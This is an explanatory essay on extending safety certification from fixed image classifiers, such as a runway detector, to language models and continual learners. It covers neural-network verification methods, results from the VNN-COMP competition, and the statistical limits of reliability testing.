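# Extending safety assurance from fixed classifiers to language models and continual learners

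## Why approval has centred on classifiers trained once and then fixed

Safety assurance consists of the activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers have long had standards for assuring conventional software in aircraft, trains and cars. Those standards are a poor fit for learned components, such as a camera program that has learned to recognise runways, because a learned component's behaviour comes from data rather than written instructions. Researchers have produced many methods to fill this gap, most of them since 2017. The methods mostly suit classifiers that developers train once on labelled examples and then freeze. How far they can serve for language models, or for systems that keep learning after they enter use, is in dispute.

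### A runway detector

Suppose a light aircraft carries a forward-looking camera, and a program must tell from each picture whether a runway lies ahead. The company Daedalean has been developing such a system. According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2024), the system recognises and tracks a runway and gives the aircraft's position relative to it.

The task can be simplified to classification. A picture is a list of $d$ numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The program is a function $f$ that turns those numbers into $K$ scores, one for each class it knows. If the classes are "runway", "road" and "neither", then $K = 3$. The class with the highest score is the answer. Working detectors return more than a class. The one in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws a box around the runway, marks its corners and attaches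 a confidence score.

The function is usually a deep neural network, which Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) define in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* as a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by *weights*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum. In one of the most common designs, it passes on zero if the sum is negative. In the survey's toy network, the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1 at the first hidden layer, so the next layer receives 1, 0 and 1. A real detector works the same way with many more weights. To train it, developers supply pictures labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores mostly agree with the labels. The weights are then fixed, so the same picture gets the same scores on every flight.

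### What counts as evidence

A *specification* is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check. "Report a runway when there is one" is not precise enough. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that no text or model can describe every way a runway may look in every light and weather, so developers use images instead, perhaps millions of them. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem with pedestrians in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. The dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is then defined using "human", and each further definition uses another term that needs defining. They conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification. A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the requirements, and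 nobody will notice it by reading the written requirements.

*Verification*, in the strict sense, is proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, one could prove that changing the brightness of a particular picture's pixels by up to one per cent, in any combination, never alters the detector's answer. If the original answer was correct, this is a case of *robustness*, which means that an output stays correct when the input changes within stated limits. Aviation standards use "verification" more loosely, for any check that a product meets its requirements. *Testing* runs the model on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the right ones. According to Huang and colleagues, proof is computationally hard even for simple properties and difficult to apply to networks of industrial size, while testing works on large networks but provides no guarantee.

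The terms *certification* and *certificate* are often confused. *Certification* is formal approval of a product by an authority or accredited body. Before the runway detector may fly, its manufacturer has to demonstrate to a body such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that it meets the requirements. In the mathematical literature, a *certificate* is a guarantee about a model's output, either absolute or with a stated probability. A research paper can therefore describe a defence against doctored images as "certified" without any authority having reviewed it, and many aircraft parts are certified without a mathematical guarantee.

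Proofs and test results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The use matters as much as the model. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that reads airport signs, and the same network could be used in different variants of the system. In one variant, it only informs the pilots. In another, its readings feed the system that steers an aircraft with no pilot in control, and the developers would expect that variant to need one of the two strictest of aviation's five assurance levels.

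### Too many pictures, and weights without meanings

A small greyscale picture, 200 pixels by 200, has 40,000 pixels. With 256 shades for each, the number of possible pictures has more than 96,000 digits, so nobody can test them all. Ordinary programs also have huge input spaces, but testers sort the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. Delseny and colleagues find such groups "extremely difficult to define" when the input is a set of pixels. For example, two pictures of the same runway taken a minute apart may differ in every pixel value.

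An inspector also cannot find the answer by examining the network's internals. Conventional avionics software must be traceable, meaning that each line of code corresponds to a requirement and each requirement to some code. Vidot and colleagues point out that a trained model lacks this correspondence. A single weight means nothing by itself, whether it is the −2 in the toy network or a number in a real one, so no weight stands for wet tarmac. In a NASA memorandum, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) say traceability breaks down where data replace written requirements, and they name perception as a function for which it is hard to establish. Inspectors are left with evidence about the function as a whole, which they gather by running it or by proving something about a region of its inputs.

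### The choice of a narrow scope

These difficulties largely explain why the engineers who first tried to fit machine learning into approval limited their scope. Delseny and colleagues wrote for a working group of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways, among others. They considered only off-line supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled data and finishes learning before the system enters service. They wrote that this restriction "seems reasonable and pragmatic in the context of certification", and called it a first step. Even within it, they found seven main challenges, each with its own list of open questions, including how to prove that a dataset represents the conditions of use. A group that cannot yet answer that question for a fixed model has little reason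 to take on one that keeps learning in service.

Vidot and colleagues adopted the same limit and gave two further reasons. They think developers can still find good algorithms for the new cockpit functions they have in mind. They also expect that, if learning ends before use, only the standards for showing compliance will need to change, not the regulations themselves. The second reason is probably stronger, because a frozen model is a finished product, which authorities already know how to approve.

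The research literature had a similar focus. Huang and colleagues surveyed 202 papers and reported that most of the effort had gone into feedforward networks, in which information passes in one direction from input to output, with image classification as one of the main tasks. They asked for work on other models. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system learns from rewards that may depend on many steps, so the analysis has to cover a sequence of observations rather than a single picture. Most of the usable evidence available in 2021 would have concerned image classifiers. Three years after the DEEL paper, Agogino and colleagues still concentrated on static feedforward networks with supervised, offline training.

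Four features make this kind of model tractable. The most obvious is that the function does not change, so the evidence engineers gather about $f$ before approval still applies to the $f$ that later runs on the aircraft.

A classifier's test data also comes labelled with the right answers, so a tester can count mistakes and compare the count with a target. The runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* has a target failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per approach. Outside contractors label its images in batches, and the developers check a random sample from each batch. Labels can also come from a simulator. The open dataset in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that draws synthetic views of runways and calculates the positions of their corners geometrically. These labels are correct by construction, though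 the synthetic runways may not look enough like real ones.

The output is then limited to $K$ numbers, and a requirement such as "the runway score is higher than the other two" is an inequality that a computer can check.

Finally, the model's developers declare its *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it is meant to work and for which they have gathered evidence. EASA's description of the Daedalean system, as quoted by AIN, covers hard-surface runways in daytime visual conditions, so the evidence does not show that the system would work on a grass strip at dusk.

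None of the four is perfectly secure, even for the runway detector. Delseny and colleagues hold that no one can guarantee in advance that a sample of images is representative, and that only some unrepresentative samples can be caught. Agogino and colleagues add that conditions in use rarely match those in development exactly, giving changes in the time of day or weather as examples. Such changes cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the data behind the evidence and the data the system receives in use. Still, with a fixed classifier, we at least know what the evidence is supposed to be about.

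### Transformers, language models and continual learners

A *transformer* is a neural network built around an operation called attention. Its input is a sequence of pieces, such as fragments of text or patches of an image, each represented by a list of numbers. Attention compares each piece with the others, turns the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and adds a blend of the others to the piece in those proportions. In "the runway was icy, so we avoided it", the word "it" can draw heavily on "runway". The proportions depend on the input, unlike the weights of an ordinary layer, which makes it harder to prove limits on the network's output.

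A *language model* is usually a transformer that generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, a program uses the scores to pick one, often partly at random, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each step is a classification with $K$ at perhaps 100,000. But with that vocabulary there are $10^{1000}$ possible replies of 200 tokens. A great many of them are acceptable answers to the same question, and others are wrong in ways that nobody thought to list.

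A *continual learner* is a system whose parameters keep changing with new data after it has entered use. The related term "online learning" is used inconsistently. Delseny and colleagues use it for learning from data acquired in operation, whereas Agogino and colleagues use it for training on examples one after another, which can happen before deployment and produce a fixed model. Agogino and colleagues also describe developers who collect data in service, retrain offline and replace the old static model with a new one. This is not continual learning, because each version stays fixed while in use.

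These categories overlap. A transformer that sorts runway pictures into three classes, and that its developers then freeze, is a fixed classifier with all four features, though its internal arithmetic is different. A language model can also be frozen, and its weights commonly stay unchanged between releases, but it lacks a single right answer to each input, a short list of outputs and, in general use, a declared domain. A runway detector that retrained itself after every landing would still output three scores, but its function would no longer be fixed. It might also lack right answers for the new pictures, since somebody would have to label them. A language model that learned in use could lack all four features.

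There are three positions on what to do about this. The most cautious is to approve only models that stay fixed or whose changes the authority has approved first. A draft aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is close to this position because it allows only supervised models that do not adapt. The second is to extend existing methods of proof and testing to cover transformers, free-form text and models that change, much as Huang and colleagues asked for research beyond the image classifier. The third is to assure the surrounding system instead, so that safety does not depend on the model alone. One way to do this is with a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that watches inputs or outputs during use and triggers a safe response when a condition fails.

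## What can be proved about a fixed classifier

Verification is the most demanding of the existing methods for assuring the safety of a frozen classifier. Researchers most often try to verify *local robustness*, meaning robustness around one particular input.

Take a picture $x$ whose right class is $c$, and choose a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far any pixel may move. Write $f_j(x')$ for the score of class $j$ on an altered picture $x'$. The network is locally robust at $x$ if

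$$f_c(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every } j \neq c \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ at each pixel } i.$$

The earlier example of one-per-cent changes in brightness corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For a 200-by-200 picture, that leaves about five shades per pixel and so $5^{40{,}000}$ possible pictures, a number with nearly 28,000 digits. A proof covers all of them at once by showing that the *margin* $f_c - f_j$ (the runway's score minus a rival's) stays above zero for every picture in the set. The tool either finds such a proof, finds an altered picture that breaks the property (a *counterexample*), or runs out of time without settling the question.

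The tool can use any positive number that is guaranteed to be no greater than the minimum margin, instead of computing the minimum exactly. Much of the research is about computing such lower bounds quickly while keeping them close enough to the minimum to be useful.

### Computing a lower bound

A network with one input is enough to show the main techniques. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. ReLU is the usual name for the step described earlier that turns negative sums into zero. The output $y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$ represents the margin, so the aim is to prove $y > 0$. A person can see that $h_1 + h_2$ equals $|x|$, which is at most 1, so $y$ never falls below 0.5. With thousands of units, nobody can see such relationships by inspection, and the tool must work unit by unit.

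*Interval bound propagation* passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since $x$ lies in [−1, 1], $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie in [0, 1]. Setting both to their maximum gives a lower bound on $y$ of $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove anything useful, because $h_1 = 1$ requires $x = 1$ while $h_2 = 1$ requires $x = -1$, and the intervals don't include which input produced each endpoint. The method is very fast, but in a deep network the looseness can grow from layer to layer.

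*Linear relaxation* keeps the record by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a unit's incoming sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If the whole range is positive the unit passes on $z$, and if the whole range is negative it passes on zero, so in both cases it already is a straight line. Only a range that straddles zero needs an approximation. The line through the two end points then lies above the bent graph,

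$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

and any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below it. In the example $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, which gives $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Substituting both,

$$y \ge 1.5 - \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{1-x}{2} = 0.5.$$

The $x$ terms cancel, which they could not do when each unit had only a range. This proves the property, and 0.5 is also the exact minimum.

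*Branch and bound* splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one separately. Here we split at $x = 0$. On the right half, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = 1.5 - x \ge 0.5$. The left half gives the same bound by symmetry. The overall bound is still 0.5 because the bound from the lines was already exact.

Cutting the range helps when the lines are loose. For example, $y = 0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ has a true minimum of 0.1 over the same range. The best available lines are $x/4$ below the first unit and $(x+1)/4$ above the second, and together they give only $y \ge -0.15$. Cutting the range at zero gives a tighter bound. On the left half, both units output zero, so $y$ is exactly 0.1. On the right half, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs at most $x/2$, so $y \ge 0.1 + x/2$, which is at least 0.1. The property holds on both halves and therefore over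 the whole range.

For a network with few inputs, a tool can split the inputs this way. For image networks it usually splits on hidden units instead. One branch covers the case where a unit's sum is positive and the other the case where it is negative, and within each branch the unit's output is a linear function of its sum. After enough splits no approximation remains, so with unlimited time the procedure settles any such question about a ReLU network. But $n$ undecided units can require $2^n$ branches.

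### ACAS Xu and the cost of exact answers

Better programming will probably not remove that exponential growth altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, in reasonable time for every network. Such a method would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable.

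The argument encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - (1-b) - c)$ outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of such units, one per clause, is zero exactly when every clause holds. A few more units rule out in-between values such as 0.5. Deciding whether the network's output can reach a certain value then amounts to deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

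This result concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are far easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 disguised puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them.

Reluplex is a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic constraints. Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, which standard software handles easily. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how quickly these choices enlarge the search. Reluplex deals with the linear part first and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), which uses Reluplex as its engine, the solver can often ignore many of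 the ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues tested a verification method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the situation of the two aircraft and gives five outputs scoring the possible turn advisories. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds for each, often in about two seconds. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

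ACAS Xu became the field's standard success story in large part because it has only five inputs, which are quantities such as distance and speed. An engineer can write a requirement in those terms, and a proof can cover wide ranges of them. This is also true of a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, in which networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Its properties include "if-then" rules, which require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the readings lie within given ranges, and seven tools settled all 62 cases. A camera, however, supplies 40,000 numbers with no individual meaning, so for images researchers have mostly had to settle for proving robustness around particular pictures.

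### Randomised smoothing

Bounding methods have to analyse the network's internal calculations. *Randomised smoothing* only has to run the network, so it suits networks of any size or design. However, its guarantee applies to a modified version of the classifier and holds only with a stated probability.

The modification is to add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and to run the network on many noisy copies. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that wins most often. Suppose the top class wins with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than

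$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius $R$ is about 1.16.

Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the pictures that the network puts in the top class all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. The centre of the cloud starts $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations inside the boundary. After the move, the probability that a noisy copy is put in the top class is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which drops to one half when $r$ reaches $R$. In any other arrangement with the same starting probability, this probability falls by less.

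Nobody can calculate the winning probability exactly for a real network, so developers take samples and use a lower confidence bound as $p$. If the network classifies all of 688 noisy copies as "runway", they can claim with 99.9 per cent confidence that the probability is at least 0.99. Raising $p$ to 0.9999 would increase $R$ to 1.86, but would require about 69,000 copies, all classified as "runway".

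The radius is a total distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), whereas $\varepsilon$ limited each pixel separately. Changing all 40,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a distance of 2, so a certificate with $R = 1.16$ does not cover the earlier one-per-cent example. It does cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which the limit $\varepsilon = 0.01$ excludes. A larger $\sigma$ would increase the radius, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ already obscures much of a picture whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and developers have to train the network to classify such noisy pictures.

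A deterministic proof from a correct tool holds for every input in the region it covers. A smoothing certificate at 99.9 per cent confidence can be false because of unlucky sampling, and 10,000 such certificates might include about ten false ones. That error rate is not the chance that an aircraft misreads a runway. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the aircraft would have to use that classifier, which means running the network many times on every camera frame. A deterministic proof covers the original network, which the aircraft can use unchanged.

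### How far the tools reach

The best evidence on deterministic proof comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues ran for the seventh time in July 2026. The main track tested thirteen tools on 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had another 245 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, normally so that the whole benchmark fits into six hours. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for giving up, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

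The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main-track instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, runs on graphics processors, and searches for the best slopes for the lines used in the relaxation. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without branch and bound. It settled 1,551, or 46 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds.

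The 94 per cent is flattering, though. Nearly a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The results for the ACAS Xu networks and for image classifiers vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per instance | α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 |
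| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 properties posed for it, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. Fifteen of the proofs took under half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Network size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on how many units have a state that is not fixed across the region being checked. The traffic-sign networks are a hundred times smaller, yet no tool proved any property of them.

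These shares don't measure the proportion of ordinary pictures for which a proof exists, because proposers select their instances. The CIFAR-100 proposers, for example, left out pictures that a simple method could already verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, produced more informative figures with a new benchmark. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks whose training had made them easier to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. On small photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 (just under one per cent), the network with the most proofs classified 84 per cent correctly, and the tool proved robustness for 66 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, the equivalent figures for the network with the most proofs were 57 and 35 per cent.

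The runway detector described earlier has a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches. That figure is not directly comparable with the share of unproved pictures, because the network might still get an unproved picture right in flight. But with a third of the pictures unproved, robustness proofs alone cannot show that a network meets such a target.

Of the networks in the competition, the two vision transformers are the closest in design to a language model. They have two and three layers, and the proposers kept them shallow and narrow because attention is hard to bound. The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one common in image networks. The transformers classify about 60 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5 per cent of the 200 instances, with pixel changes of at most 1/255.

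Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200, in about a second each. There is reason to doubt this result. The proposers had removed nearly all the pictures with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "robust" every time would probably not be penalised, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also settled only 24.5 per cent of CIFAR-100 and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The 61.5 per cent is the safer figure. Another benchmark includes networks that generate road scenes and contain vision transformers. Some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters, but each has only five inputs.

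Progress since the previous year seems uneven. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) recorded 64.5 per cent for α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, compared with 80 per cent in 2026. Its result rose from 87.5 to 88.5 per cent on TinyImageNet and fell from 62.5 to 61.5 per cent on the vision transformers. The selection of pictures seems to change each year, so differences of a point mean little. The gain on CIFAR-100 looks real, but there is no sign of one on the vision transformers.

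Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. A new tool called Agate gave the most, 955, and its developer reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count missing or invalid counterexamples together with false proofs, so these totals do not measure unsoundness alone. False proofs are worse for safety and harder to catch. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, and they can detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One benchmark hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks tend to miss them. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on that benchmark's 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN incurred its only one there. In the longer term the organisers want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

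### What a proof leaves out

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the number of pictures in that neighbourhood has nearly 28,000 digits, while the number of all possible pictures has more than 96,000. Repeating the proof for 10,000 pictures adds four digits to the first number. The frame the camera takes a second later is almost certainly outside all of these neighbourhoods. Developers can argue that the network will probably behave the same way on that frame because it is similar to the pictures already covered, but this argument is not a proof.

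Rain, a long shadow or a slightly different angle can alter thousands of pixels in an image of a runway by far more than one per cent, but the image still shows a runway. Some researchers therefore describe such changes with a few numbers and prove robustness over ranges of those numbers. In MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor scenes, the numbers describe the camera's position and rotation. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of the classifier to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 instances. A proof here holds only for slants the second network can produce, and data are needed to show whether real handwriting slants in the same way.

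The specification can also be wrong. A network that answers "runway" to every picture is robust around every picture of a runway, for any $\varepsilon$. If someone has labelled a road as a runway, a tool may prove that the network robustly classifies the road as a runway. Translating a specification into a tool's input can also introduce errors. Until 2026 the competition's format for writing properties had no well-defined syntax, and each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar.

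Finally, the verified network may differ from the one in the aircraft. Benchmark proposers often simplify a model before anyone can verify it, and a proof about the simplified model does not apply to the original. For one benchmark, they replaced the main body of YOLOv2, a program that locates objects in pictures, with a much smaller network. For another, they retrained a tree of several networks as a single network.

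Even with identical weights, a deployed network can compute different outputs from the one that was verified. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order in which it adds. When Ladner and colleagues checked counterexamples, they had to fix the software versions and allow a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, because a borderline case can pass on one implementation and fail on another. A manufacturer who wants to rely on a proof would have to show that the margin is larger than the rounding error on the aircraft's own processor, and that the code that crops and scales the camera image gives the network the same numbers assumed in the proof.

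## What testing can show about a fixed classifier

Testing provides evidence about the many pictures that no robustness proof covers. Testers sample pictures from the conditions in which the detector will fly, count its mistakes, and infer how often it will fail on other pictures from those conditions. The result applies to the whole range of use, but only as a failure rate with a stated confidence.

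### How many tests a claim needs

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the detector fails on any one approach to a runway. If approaches are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A long clean run is therefore unlikely if $p$ is large. To turn this into a bound, testers look for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

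$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ failure-free tests, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability $p$ is at most $3/n$. This bound uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. The same calculation, with 99.9 per cent confidence and $p = 0.01$, produced the 688 noisy copies needed for randomised smoothing.

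The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, which a detector worse than the claim will pass less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that this particular detector has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. That probability also depends on what we believed about the detector before the test.

Testing the runway detector against its target of one failure in 10,000 approaches requires exactly 29,956 approaches without a failure. At five minutes each, that is about 2,500 hours of flying, which is expensive but possible. A test plan that allows one failure requires about 47,000 approaches, and allowing two raises that to about 63,000.

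Retraining the network on the pictures it failed on produces a different function, so the count of tests starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about repairs to ordinary programs. A bad repair can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and apparently the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

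### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

A system that runs continuously and has $\lambda$ failures per hour has a chance $e^{-\lambda t}$ of surviving $t$ hours, and the same reasoning gives a failure-free test time of $t \approx 3/\lambda$. The requirement most often quoted for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support it.

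The requirement is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers should expect to wait to see one failure. The software in their example has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the expected wait is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

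They then examined two ways around the problem. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. For one real program, the extrapolation reached the required rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Moderate testing cannot show that failures are independent either, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would most likely show no coincident failure in a century of testing. Networks trained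 on the same pictures seem even less likely to fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which a tester updates an initial belief. A tester who starts with no opinion and then sees $t_0$ hours without failure should give a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to surviving another $t$ hours. This probability is one half when $t = t_0$, so an even chance of surviving a further billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. Prior evidence would shorten the testing only if it were very strong. In one of their examples, a tester who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the median life is a million hours must already believe something close to that before the test.

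Standards have not settled what testing can show. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating systems at its strictest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing can still support more modest claims. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that others had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Cheap computers now allow enormous simulated test campaigns, so the doubt is now about whether the simulator and the judge of right answers can be trusted. Testing can feasibly show that the runway detector meets its target.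 If the aircraft as a whole needs a far lower failure rate, something other than tests of the detector has to make up the difference.

### Conditions behind the bound

The formula $3/n$ holds only if the system stays the same, the tests are independent draws from the conditions of use, and somebody can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

A frozen detector stays the same almost by definition, provided that the tests use the same camera, image processing and computer that will be used in flight. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure probability drifted over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which would take even more testing.

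The requirement about draws is harder to meet. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from the inspection company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, explains that development data and the data met in use should come from the same unchanging real-world process, with each sample independent of the others. Video frames are not independent, because a low sun that dazzles the camera in one frame will dazzle it in the next. Ten five-minute approaches filmed at ten frames a second provide 30,000 frames, but the number of independent samples is closer to ten. Even separate approaches share the same light if they are made to one airport on one afternoon.

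A narrow operational design domain makes it easier to match test images to operating conditions. If the detector is approved only for hard runways in daytime visual conditions, testers can use flight records to choose airports, months and hours in roughly the proportions expected in service. Replacing real images with simulated ones would make the match worse.

Good engineering practice can also make test results misleading. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe a verification data set, produced independently of the training data, to which engineers may add cases chosen for a particular purpose. Difficult cases help engineers find faults, but if half the pictures show runways in heavy glare, which is rarer in service, the failure count no longer estimates the real failure rate. A team that retrains the classifier and tests it again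 on the same pictures will eventually have a version that passes partly by luck, so Winter and colleagues want test data that the developers have never seen.

Labels for runway pictures are good but imperfect. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test of 30,000 approaches contains about 30 wrong labels, far more than the three failures expected from a detector that exactly meets its target. Most of the wrong labels will show up as apparent failures, which testers can check by looking at the picture again. The dangerous case is a taxiway that both the labeller and the detector mistake for a runway, because the test counts it as a success. Testers could catch many such cases by comparing the detector's answer with the aircraft's recorded position and the surveyed position of the runway. Choosing representative test cases and judging answers are both much harder for language models, and *Reliability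 is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists intents, languages, expertise and document types among the circumstances whose frequencies testers would need to know.

### Weighting failures by frequency of use

A single failure rate hides where the failures occur. An *operational profile* is a description of how often each kind of input arises in use, and testers can combine it with separate failure rates. They divide the inputs into cells, estimate the failure probability $\lambda_i$ in each cell, and weight it by the share of use $w_i$ that falls there:

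$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i.$$

Here is an example with invented figures for one detector at two airports:

| Situation | Failure probability | Share of approaches, airport A | Share of approaches, airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.00001 | 90% | 90.5% |
| Haze | 0.0001 | 9% | 9% |
| Low sun ahead | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Overall failure probability** | | **0.00012** | **0.00007** |

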